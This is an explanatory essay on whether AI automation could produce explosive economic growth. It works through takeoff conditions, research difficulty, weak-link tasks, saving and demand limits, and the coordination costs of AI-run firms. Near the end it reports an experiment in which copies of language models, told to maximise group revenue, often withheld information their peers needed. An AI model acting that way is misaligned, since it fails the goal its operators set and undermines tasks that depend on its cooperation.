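To keep productivity growing at the same rate, research effort has to rise by φ/λ percent for every 1% rise in productivity. The ratio φ/λ is the research difficulty, *d*. If *d* is 3, productivity growth of 1% a year requires research effort to grow by 3% a year. If research effort grows by only 1% a year, in line with the workforce, productivity growth eventually settles at a third of a percent a year.

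Jones attributes about 1.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s to productivity. Of this, 0.7 points came from a rising share of people doing research, 0.3 from better use of talent and other resources, and only 0.3 from population growth. The share of people in research can't rise forever, so in Jones's model, growth will slow if people rather than machines keep doing the research.

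The usual estimate of *d* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides US spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could hire. In the 2017 working paper, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth fell somewhat, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year. Productivity rose by about 1.5% a year, and dividing 5.1 by 1.5 gives a *d* of 3.4. Economists who use the published version usually put *d* at about 3.

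The value of *d* varies enormously between industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Yet *d* for chips is only 0.2, because progress over that period was so fast, at 35% a year. One estimate for corn yields is 7.2.

### More inventions, displaced sooner

Growth per researcher can fall without researchers finding fewer useful ideas. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of a firm's research had doubled since the 1970s. Spending on research also grew, and they argue that managers would have noticed and cut their budgets if research had really become 8% to 10% less productive every year.

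They attribute the higher return to innovations displacing one another faster. A firm keeps investing in research until the return just covers its costs, which include the value lost when a rival makes the results obsolete. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell over the period, so faster obsolescence is the most likely explanation. One of their examples is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979. More than 18 rivals were soon developing new features, and a program that Lotus released in 1983 replaced VisiCalc as market leader.

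Suppose a company writes a program that is 5% better than the leading one and takes over a market worth $100 million a year. The company gains $100 million in sales, but its customers gain only about $5 million worth of better software. Research can therefore become more profitable for firms while adding less to the economy. In support of this view, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that patents per unit of research are rising.

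The cause matters less for predicting a takeoff than it might seem, because *d* measures how much research the whole economy has to add to raise its productivity, including research that mostly displaces a rival's product. But if rivalry is the cause, *d* might fall if researchers competed less, and rise if automation let more rivals enter each market.

### The condition for a takeoff

Under full automation, an economy can buy research effort just as it buys machines. Suppose output is

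$$Y = A K^{a}$$

where *K* includes all reproducible inputs. The economy spends one fixed share of its output on new capital and another on research.

Once capital has caught up, a 1% improvement in productivity raises output by 1/(1 − *a*) percent, or 4% if *a* is 0.75. Research spending also rises by 4%, since it is a fixed share of output. With *d* at 3, the economy needs only 3% more research to keep productivity growing at the same rate, so growth speeds up.

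If *a* is 0.6, the same improvement raises research spending by only 2.5%, which is less than the 3% required, and growth fades. Growth therefore accelerates if 1/(1 − *a*) is greater than *d*, or equivalently if

$$a + \frac{1}{d} > 1$$

If the sum is exactly 1, growth can continue at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, growth fades. Trammell and Korinek give the same condition in different symbols.

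When *d* is 3, the dividing line is *a* = 2/3. At that value, doubling all reproducible inputs multiplies output by 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or 1.59. Losses from size would therefore prevent a takeoff only if doubling the economy's machines, factories and power stations raised output by less than 59%. In the made-up example of Williamson's firm, doubling the staff still raised output by 94%.

The table shows how the dividing line depends on *d*.

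| Research difficulty (*d*) | Value of *a* at the dividing line | Extra output from doubling all reproducible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.40 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 59% |
| 3.4 | 0.71 | 63% |
| 4.5 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 87% |

The lowest value of *d* comes from work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, which Trammell and Korinek cite. As a larger share of the population went into research, the average ability of researchers fell, so counting researchers exaggerates how much research effort has grown. An AI developer could avoid this problem by running more copies of its best model.

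The row for 4.5 adjusts for a difference in units. In the condition for a takeoff, a 1% rise in *A* means 1% more output from the same inputs. Jones measures productivity in labour-augmenting units, which treat better technology as if it made each worker more productive. Since labour receives about two thirds of income, a 1% rise in his measure raises output by only about two thirds of a percent. A *d* of 3 in his units is therefore a *d* of 4.5 in the condition's units, which moves the dividing line from 0.67 to 0.78.

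The estimate by Bloom and colleagues may not need the same conversion. Their series since 1950 comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of multifactor productivity, which is normally another name for total factor productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu use the estimate without converting it and put the dividing line at 0.68. A reasonable range for the dividing line is therefore 0.67 to 0.78, and even 0.78 implies large losses from size.

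### Harder ideas alone do not stop a takeoff

If an economy can always copy itself, *a* is 1, so *a* + 1/*d* exceeds 1 however high *d* is. Like the toy economy, it grows exponentially even if technology never improves. Its research spending therefore grows exponentially too, and the resulting improvements in technology make growth accelerate.

Harder ideas slow the acceleration. If the toy economy also spends a fixed share of its output on research, the growth rate of its capital takes about ten years to rise from 15% to 35% with *d* at 3, and more than ninety years with *d* at 30. These figures assume twice as much research makes progress twice as fast. The acceleration would end if the number of technologies to discover were finite, because *d* would then rise without limit. The economy could still grow at a constant rate by copying itself.

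Automating research without automating production has a much weaker effect. People would remain the scarce input in production, and better technology could not keep expanding the workforce. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if *d* is 3 in labour-augmenting units, population growth of 1% a year would support long-run productivity growth of 0.5% a year with automated research, compared with 0.33% when people do the research.

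### Falling just short

An economy slightly below the dividing line doesn't level off in any ordinary sense. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *d* is 3, twice as much research makes progress twice as fast, and capital never wears out. In the long run, output grows in proportion to *t*<sup>14</sup>, where *t* is time in years. Productivity grows as *t*<sup>5</sup> and capital as *t*<sup>15</sup>, so the exponent for output is 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 14.

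The growth rate on this path is 14/*t*, so the economy reaches about year 47 when its growth rate is 30% a year, and that rate halves by about year 93. Output is then 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384, times as large as in year 47. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy would use up its five-thousandfold margin of sunlight before its growth rate halved.

The table gives the same calculation for other values of *a*, with *d* still at 3.

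| *a* | Output grows as | Years for growth to fall from 30% to 15% | Increase in output over those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | *t*<sup>1.7</sup> | 6 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.5 | *t*<sup>5</sup> | 17 | 32-fold |
| 0.6 | *t*<sup>14</sup> | 47 | 16,384-fold |
| 0.65 | *t*<sup>59</sup> | 197 | About 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>-fold |

Growth fades faster if capital wears out. With *a* at 0.6 and a constant rate of wear, output eventually grows as *t*<sup>5</sup> instead of *t*<sup>14</sup>, but output still rises 32-fold each time the growth rate halves.

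A plateau in level requires losses that get worse as the economy grows, so that *a* itself falls towards zero. One formula with this property is

$$Y = A\,\frac{K}{1 + K/1000}$$

When *K* is small, doubling it almost doubles output, so *a* is close to 1. As *K* grows, *a* falls to two thirds when *K* reaches 500 and to a tenth when *K* reaches 9,000. With technology fixed, output can never exceed 1,000 times *A*.

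This economy could take off, then slow down only after it had grown past the size at which *a* fell below the dividing line. Early measurements of *a* would be close to 1, so they would give little warning of the slowdown.

Even this ceiling rises if research continues. With *d* at 3 and output close to the ceiling, output eventually grows as the square root of time, so each doubling takes three times as long as the economy has already spent on that path. An economy at year 50, for example, doubles its output by year 200 and again by year 800. Output would stop rising altogether only if technology stopped improving, or if the losses from size cancelled the benefits of better technology as well as those of more capital.

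### How much research can happen at once?

In the semi-endogenous model, technology can improve at any speed if there are enough researchers. The economist Philip Trammell doubts this in an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. He gives the example of an assembly line, where more engineers will speed up improvements, but even an infinite number could improve the line only so much in five minutes. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

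Suppose productivity can't grow by more than 5% a year, however many AI systems do research. If *a* is 1, economic growth still accelerates, but its rate takes about 14 years to double, ignoring wear. If *a* is below 1, growth settles at a constant rate of 5% divided by 1 − *a*, which is 50% a year if *a* is 0.9 and 12.5% if *a* is 0.6. This limit on parallel research therefore slows a takeoff, and if there is any loss from size, the growth rate eventually plateaus.

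The combination slows growth more if ideas also keep getting harder to find. Once extra researchers no longer help, productivity growth falls towards zero, and output growth eventually fades for any constant *a* below 1. Even an *a* of 0.9 would then prevent a permanent takeoff, though growth could still accelerate before research reached its ceiling.

AI might raise the ceiling, however. Trammell thinks the ceiling exists partly because human brains communicate slowly, which makes it hard to divide a large project among many people. AI developers could build larger systems rather than more systems, and a single integrated system might avoid much of that difficulty. He therefore thinks the usual model could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about automated research, though he still finds it useful for modest extrapolations.

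Competition could also limit the speed of research. A company that spends $1 billion on an invention earning $2 billion a year needs six months to recover its money. If rivals replace the invention after three months, the company loses half its investment. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which this prevents explosive growth, because companies stop investing once they expect inventions to become obsolete too quickly. Trammell sees a similar problem among developers of language models, whose customers soon switch when a competitor releases a better one. This limit depends on how society pays for research, and a government that funded it directly would not need to earn a profit on each invention.

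### How far can anyone extrapolate?

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They thought scarce inputs such as land and energy were unlikely to prevent explosive growth by holding down returns to scale, partly because measured returns are well above 0.68. They thought research becoming harder was very unlikely to prevent it.

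One of their calculations uses the history of growth, which has become roughly thirty times faster since the agricultural era. They count one bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. A statistical rule for estimating the chance of rare events gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth accelerates a further tenfold. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single bottleneck. They settled on a lower figure because replacing human workers with AI could produce explosive growth for a time, even if research added little.

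Erdil and Besiroglu also concede some truth to the objection that doubling output may be harder with more machines than with more people. An economy whose population doubles can supply the same goods to twice as many people, but one that only doubles its machines has to supply more to the same people, which may be harder without better products. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people consume far less than the richest do today, so output could grow a great deal before this became a problem.

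In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objected to the whole approach, arguing that explosive growth follows trivially from a fragile assumption. In a model with fixed technology, growth eventually stops if *a* is even slightly below 1, and output becomes infinite in finite time if *a* is slightly above 1.

That criticism applies to models without research. When gains from better technology fund more research, growth accelerates at any value above about 0.7, and steady growth requires an exact value. Hammond acknowledges that research moves the threshold to 0.68, but he doubts that the estimate of *d* behind it will hold. He expects the return to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If 1/*d* fell from about a third to a tenth, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and much smaller losses from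 size could prevent a takeoff.

The historical evidence on whether *d* is rising is hard to interpret. According to Trammell, Michael Kremer's estimates for the long period before modern growth suggest that doubling the population doubled productivity growth, so ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find. Trammell once took the contrast with the past century as a sign that *d* would keep rising. He has since changed his mind, because earlier progress mostly supported more people, while modern progress mostly creates new and better goods. The early data are also very poor.

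Hammond's other main objection is that increasing returns in one industry do not imply increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may reinvest its profits in better ways of making pizza, but eventually people have enough pizza and want hamburgers, and much of what the pizzeria has learned does not help make them. This objection is a good reason not to apply the *d* of 0.2 for computer chips to the rest of the economy. It matters less for the estimate of about 3, which comes from the productivity of the whole US economy and so already reflects the work of developing new kinds of goods.

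Hammond nevertheless expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically. He prefers Thomas Philippon's account of history, in which productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage, and a major technology occasionally increases that amount. On this view, AI would speed up growth temporarily. Hammond struggles to imagine growth staying at 30% a year.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from the same year, Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed about how much to trust the models. Clancy argued that economists leave out details that matter little in the economies they study but could matter a great deal in a very different one. Besiroglu replied that growth had accelerated by a similar factor after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that several East Asian economies had grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer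 countries. Clancy answered that neither kind of growth came from a sudden increase in the supply of intelligence.

Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Both had in mind AI that could do most or all human tasks, and explosive growth that lasted at least a decade.

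## What else could hold growth down when machines do most of the work?

Growth could also level off for reasons other than size. People might still do a few essential tasks themselves, for example, or they might save too little to pay for the machines. Some of these obstacles would keep growth low permanently, while others would only delay a takeoff.

### The slowest essential task

When machines make something much cheaper, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slower ones, perhaps including many services, expand. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applied this observation to automation and concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential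 and yet hard to improve".

Take an economy in which machines do one task (*M*), people do another (*H*), and both matter equally. Output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Sigma (σ), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for the other. When σ is below 1, the economy needs both. If σ is 0.5, each exponent is −1, and the formula becomes

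$$Y = \frac{2}{1/M + 1/H}$$

As *M* grows without limit, 1/*M* approaches zero and output approaches 2*H*. From then on, output can grow only as fast as people get better at their task. In the table, machines get 20% better at their task every year and people get 1% better at theirs.

| Year | Machine task | Human task | Output | Growth over the next year | Share of spending on the machine task |
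|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 619 | 110 | 187 | 3.5% | 15% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 122 | 237 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 30 | 23,738 | 135 | 268 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

By year 30, the machines do more than 200 times as much as they did at the start, and improving them further adds almost nothing to growth. Economists call the human task a weak link because other tasks cannot replace it and it improves slowly, which holds back total output.

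A weak link can produce the same relationship between capital and output as a limit on size. The earlier formula for an economy with a ceiling, *AK*/(1 + *K*/1000), equals *A*/(1/*K* + 1/1000). Apart from a constant, this is the two-task formula with capital doing the machine task and the human task fixed at 1,000. We therefore couldn't tell from data on capital and output alone which kind of limit an economy had reached. But automating the human task would remove the weak link without reducing losses from size.

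If automation keeps spreading to new tasks, growth can stay steady instead of fading. Each newly automated task raises capital's share of income, while falling prices for what older machines produce lower it. Aghion and his coauthors describe conditions under which these two effects cancel out, so that growth and capital's share both stay constant even when automation is nearly complete. This would explain how growth stayed so steady during the twentieth century while so much work was automated.

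The same reasoning applies to research. If drug development combines design and clinical trials the way the two-task formula combines its tasks, infinitely fast design can at most double the research effort. Aghion and colleagues add that AI might slow or end growth if some research still needs people and AI helps rivals take over innovators' markets, because fewer people would then invest in new ideas.

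### How tightly do weak links hold?

The answer depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital, most of which estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates can include replacement that happens because firms automate more tasks. Since σ is measured with the set of automated tasks fixed, it should be lower than the estimates.

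Spending on computers fits this view. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%. But most of those computers were tools for people, so the figures are weaker evidence about machines that replace people.

Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now receive a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. Jones and Tonetti show that output would rise by a factor of

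$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table shows the result for software, for cognitive work (assumed to receive half of all pay, or a third of GDP), and for everything except the last 5% of GDP.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
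| All but 5% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48%. But moving about half of the economy's labour would take years, and not everyone would be good at their new work.

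### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti divide the growth of total factor productivity into two parts. The first is the improvement that would have happened without machines, mainly from people getting better at their tasks. The second is capital's share of income multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the first part was −0.1% a year. Capital's share averaged 0.35 and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, so the second part added about 1.3 points. Together they give the observed growth of 1.2% a year.

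To separate the two parts, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each had been automated at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, each year taking over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, because machines would have kept getting better at a fixed set of tasks while the remaining tasks limited output. On this account, growth came from automating one weak link after another with fast-improving machines.

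Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the speed of automation, which they call a "heroic measurement", and their results depend heavily on it. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and improvements unrelated to automation could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of annual growth.

### What happens to the last few tasks?

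Jones and Tonetti assume in their projections that machines take over research as well as production, and they set research difficulty at 3. In one version, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in private business. In the other, machines across the whole economy improve as they have in the computer sector, where their rate of improvement exceeded people's by 9.5 percentage points a year.

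At the private business pace, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under steady growth. At the computer pace, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect the outcome to fall between these two extremes. The figures come from their March 2026 draft, in which they warn that the numbers may change. They reissued the paper in November.

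The long run depends on whether any tasks remain for people:

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Growth per person at the private business pace | Growth per person at the computer pace |
|---|---|---|
| About 3%, permanently | Falls to about 0.5% a year | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Approaches 19% a year | Explodes before 2060 |
| None | Explodes | Explodes before 2060 |

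Weak links therefore lower growth permanently only if some of them last forever. Otherwise they delay the rise in growth, though possibly by a very long time. At the private business pace, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years.

The 19% is less certain than the other entries. In the model, long-run growth equals population growth, here 1% a year, multiplied by Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ measures how strongly ideas, output and automation reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95, which gives the 19%. A value of 0.90 would give 9%, and a value above 1 would make growth accelerate without limit.

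In *Data-Driven Automation*, the loop between capital and data can produce runaway growth even if machines and people complement each other at any given moment. This supports the view that weak links mainly delay such growth.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks could stay human for at least the next several decades, such as calming a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. Better robots could probably take over the rewiring, but spectators may want human players however good the machines get. Under full automation, the only human tasks left as weak links are those that people prefer humans to do.

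A preference for human service could hold growth down permanently only if people gave up very little of the service as its relative price rose. Their spending on it would then grow until it took up nearly all their income. It is hard to imagine people spending that much on football tickets, and a little easier to imagine it for care. If they cut back enough to keep the service a small share of their spending, the preference would hardly affect growth.

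### Growth of 15% by 2030

Charles Jones also coauthored *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which includes a much faster path among its projections of what AI might do to the US economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, and GDP that year is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, it is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, it is 32% higher, and the economy is growing at 15% a year.

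The scenarios use the same equations and the same σ of 0.5. They differ in how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, how often it replaces people instead of assisting them, how many new human tasks appear, and how hard it is for displaced workers to change jobs. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. The gap between half a point and 15% therefore comes mostly from assumptions about AI and its adoption.

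The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic develops the AI system Claude. Korinek heads Anthropic's transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), and McCrory, another coauthor, is an economist there. Jones is a professor at Stanford. An AI company has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy, but the paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions.

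Growth of 15% would probably not last in this model. It comes from AI spreading quickly through cognitive work. Because the model leaves out advances in robotics, physical tasks would increasingly limit growth. With σ at 0.5, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would multiply output by 1.5, or by 2 if the displaced workers all moved to other tasks. An economy growing 15% a year would exhaust gains of that size in about three to five years, though extra investment could lengthen that period. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics.

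They also find that automated research adds little, because research still needs physical work. It raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario. They think this is probably a lower bound, because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

Most people expect much less than the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median answers produced a path close to the substantial scenario. Karger and colleagues found that the median respondent in each group they surveyed, including AI company employees, expected growth of 2.5% a year by 2030.

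### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe AI's abilities are already growing explosively. Still, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they call economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

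They recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. Even their baseline would roughly double the economy in 15 years, while growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large.

Moll and Imas acknowledge that standard growth theory does not rule this out, but they argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once. They make no claims about 2080 or 2100, so they do not need to separate delays from permanent limits. The last column of the table separates the two, using the models discussed so far.

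| Assumption | What could go wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | Firms adopt AI slowly | Delay |
| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | Messy jobs, a taste for human contact, scarce physical inputs | Lower growth for as long as the scarcity or taste lasts |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Workers lose income, or firms hold back | Delay, unless investment stays low |
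| AI causes no cyber incidents that destroy economic value | Attacks on firms or infrastructure | A single loss of output, or lower growth if attacks never stop |
| Automated research makes technology grow explosively | Research still has slow steps | No acceleration, though growth could still be fast |

Cyberattacks can permanently lower growth because they act like extra wear on capital. The automated toy economy grows by 15% a year when 5% of its capital wears out annually. If attacks destroyed another 5% every year, growth would fall to 10%.

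The claim that all five assumptions must hold seems too strong. Erdil and Besiroglu's model economy grew by more than 30% a year with no improvement in technology, so double-digit growth does not strictly require explosive progress in research. The main reasons to expect slower growth over the next 10 to 15 years are slow adoption and the things machines will not yet be able to make.

Many people at AI companies disagree. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. The best-developed argument for fast growth from partial automation comes from Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. In its simulations, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and reaching 30% growth requires automating about 50–70% of them.

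This is compatible with weak links, because a limited gain can produce very fast growth if it arrives quickly. A 50% gain amounts to growth of 22% a year if it takes two years, but only about 2% a year if it takes twenty. Erdil and Besiroglu list rapid automation over a brief period as one of three possible sources of explosive growth. The main disagreement is then about how fast firms will put AI to work, and Epoch's percentages do not settle that. Such a burst would also end once the easily automated tasks ran out, unless machines moved on to the rest.

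### Who buys what the machines make?

Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 to workers, who spend 90% of their income, and 40 to owners of capital, who spend half of theirs. Consumers buy 74 units, which leaves 26 for investment. If automation shifts 15 units of income from workers to owners, as in the extreme scenario, consumers buy only 68 units, and firms must invest 32 for the economy to sell everything it makes.

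If firms invest too little, goods go unsold, firms lay off workers, and output falls below what the machines could produce. Imas concludes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that job losses could reduce demand enough to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts, but that the economy would shrink only under extreme assumptions. A government could support demand by giving people a stake in capital through a sovereign wealth fund. Lost demand of this kind mostly delays growth, because the economy could still produce the goods.

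Even if firms invest enough, weak consumer demand could later hold growth down. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market. AI innovators might then earn too little from that market to keep innovating.

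In the example, an innovator who captures 1% of consumer spending earns 0.74 units before the shift and 0.68 after it. If consumption fell to 40% of output, she would earn 0.40. But if output also doubled, she would earn 0.80, more than she started with. Her earnings fall only if consumers' share of output drops faster than output rises. Even if they don't fall, they could still lag behind the cost of research. Some innovators also sell to other firms, and the market for better robots would grow along with investment. But those firms eventually need customers of their own, so this might only delay the problem.

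Whether this would lower growth permanently depends on how far consumers' share falls. If it drops once and then stabilises, innovators put a smaller share of output into research, and technology ends up less advanced than it would have been. In the semi-endogenous model, that delays a takeoff but does not change whether one happens. Growth would be permanently lower only if the returns to innovation kept shrinking relative to its cost. The problem may also correct itself, because slower innovation would slow the automation that was reducing consumers' share.

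*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) presents a bleaker model, in which smart machines can shrink the customer base for what they produce, so that more supply leads over time to less demand. In the model, redistribution aimed at particular skills and generations can prevent this, but less targeted policies, such as requiring technology to be open source, can make it worse.

### Saving enough to build the machines

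Low saving could hold growth down, because the income that owners save can pay for more machines. In a simulation in *Saving for the Machines* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026), the economy grows by 11.7% a year if households choose the best saving rate for themselves, and by 2.2% if saving stays at 23%, the model's benchmark for the United States. Technology follows the same path in both cases. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that saving rises in the first case mainly because automation gives capital a larger share of income.

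A formula in a technical note from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving helps explain why saving matters so much. If machines can do all the work, growth (*g*) is

$$g = s\,q - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, *q* is the yearly output from a dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year, which the table assumes is 5%.

| Saving rate | Growth if *q* is 1/3 | Growth if *q* is 2/3 |
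|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| 30% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 28.3% |

The first column uses roughly today's ratio of output to capital and comes close to both of Fernández-Villaverde's results. His model is more elaborate, but the formula suggests that the fast path may require people to save about half of the economy's output.

They would have a strong reason to save more. In the simulation, the yield on ten-year bonds after inflation rises from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation arrives. The actual US yield was only 2.77% on October 20, 2026, well below the simulation's starting figure, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

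Households that spend all their income could not earn those returns. In the benchmark calculation, their loss is equivalent to two fifths to two thirds of their consumption. Keeping their consumption on its previous trend would temporarily cost up to a fifth of GDP. If all of that came out of saving, the saving rate in the table would fall from 50% to 30% and growth from 11.7% to 5%. A tax that reduced wealthy owners' consumption instead would slow growth less.

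A shortage of savings may also slow growth at the start. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) looks for the point at which income from capital and artificial labour provides enough savings to pay for further automation. Suppose machines earn 40 units a year and their owners save half. If maintaining the machines and automating more work costs 25 units, the owners are 5 short and need other people's savings. Once the machines earn 50, their owners can cover the full cost. An economy below that point could automate slowly for a long time before speeding up.

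Under full automation, the saving rate affects growth permanently, unlike in Solow's model. An economy that saved 23% forever could therefore stay near 2.7% growth if technology didn't improve. Improving technology would make that limit temporary. If output per dollar of machines doubled, growth would reach 10.3% with no extra saving. The doubling would take about 54 years at productivity growth of 1.3% a year, though automated research might make it much faster.

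## Would AI workers escape the coordination costs that limit human organisations?

Many explanations of why firms stop growing are based on human weaknesses. Managers run out of time, employees' goals differ from their employers', and people distort information as they pass it on. If machines did all the work, some of these problems might disappear, and an economy could grow much larger before coordination slowed it down. But experiments with today's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser, suggest that other problems would remain.

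### Workers who want the same thing

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, considered companies run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Copies of one AGI would have the same or nearly the same values, so they could ask each other for information and trust the answer.

People often miss trades that would benefit both sides because they can't trust each other's claims. Suppose a monopolist makes a machine for $60 and sells it for $100. A company that values it at $80 goes without, even though a sale would create $20 of value. The monopolist can't offer a discount to every customer who claims to value the machine at $80, because other customers would make the same claim. If copies of one AGI ran both companies, the buyer would tell the truth and the sale would go through. Dai concluded that companies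 could keep merging without the usual losses.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah was partly persuaded, but pointed out that shared values don't remove the cost of communicating. In the large companies Shah had worked for, the trouble was that the plan was too big and complicated to understand easily. Dai replied that each division could work like a separate company, with a chief executive who stepped in only on the rare occasions when coordination would help. Williamson thought human headquarters could never credibly promise this kind of selective intervention, but it seems much more plausible if nobody has a reason to cheat. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that even people with perfectly matched values might coordinate badly.

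However, copies of the same model don't necessarily cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a simple game and told them to maximise the group's revenue. To complete its tasks, each copy needed pieces of information that others held. Copies could send a piece without penalty and still keep it. Agents that always asked for what they needed and sent what others asked for could complete 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The eight models in the experiment, all from 2025, managed between 6% and 79% of that.

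Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, copies of OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the best possible score. When the program made the requests and o3 answered them, the copies reached only 15%. The copies could play well but often didn't send what others needed. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models with this problem, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the scores of models that shared readily but played badly. Since such simple remedies helped, the failure looks more like a flaw in these models' training than a permanent effect of size.

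### Moving knowledge to the centre

Copies could also share what they know. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central copy would absorb everything the others learned and create new specialists as needed. The copies would exchange their internal numerical states instead of sentences, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication. In Williamson's model, so little miscommunication would almost remove the limit on a firm's size.

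Patel gives his essay a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also says firms might choose to keep communicating in something like words, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters. If so, some of the information loss in a hierarchy may be useful.

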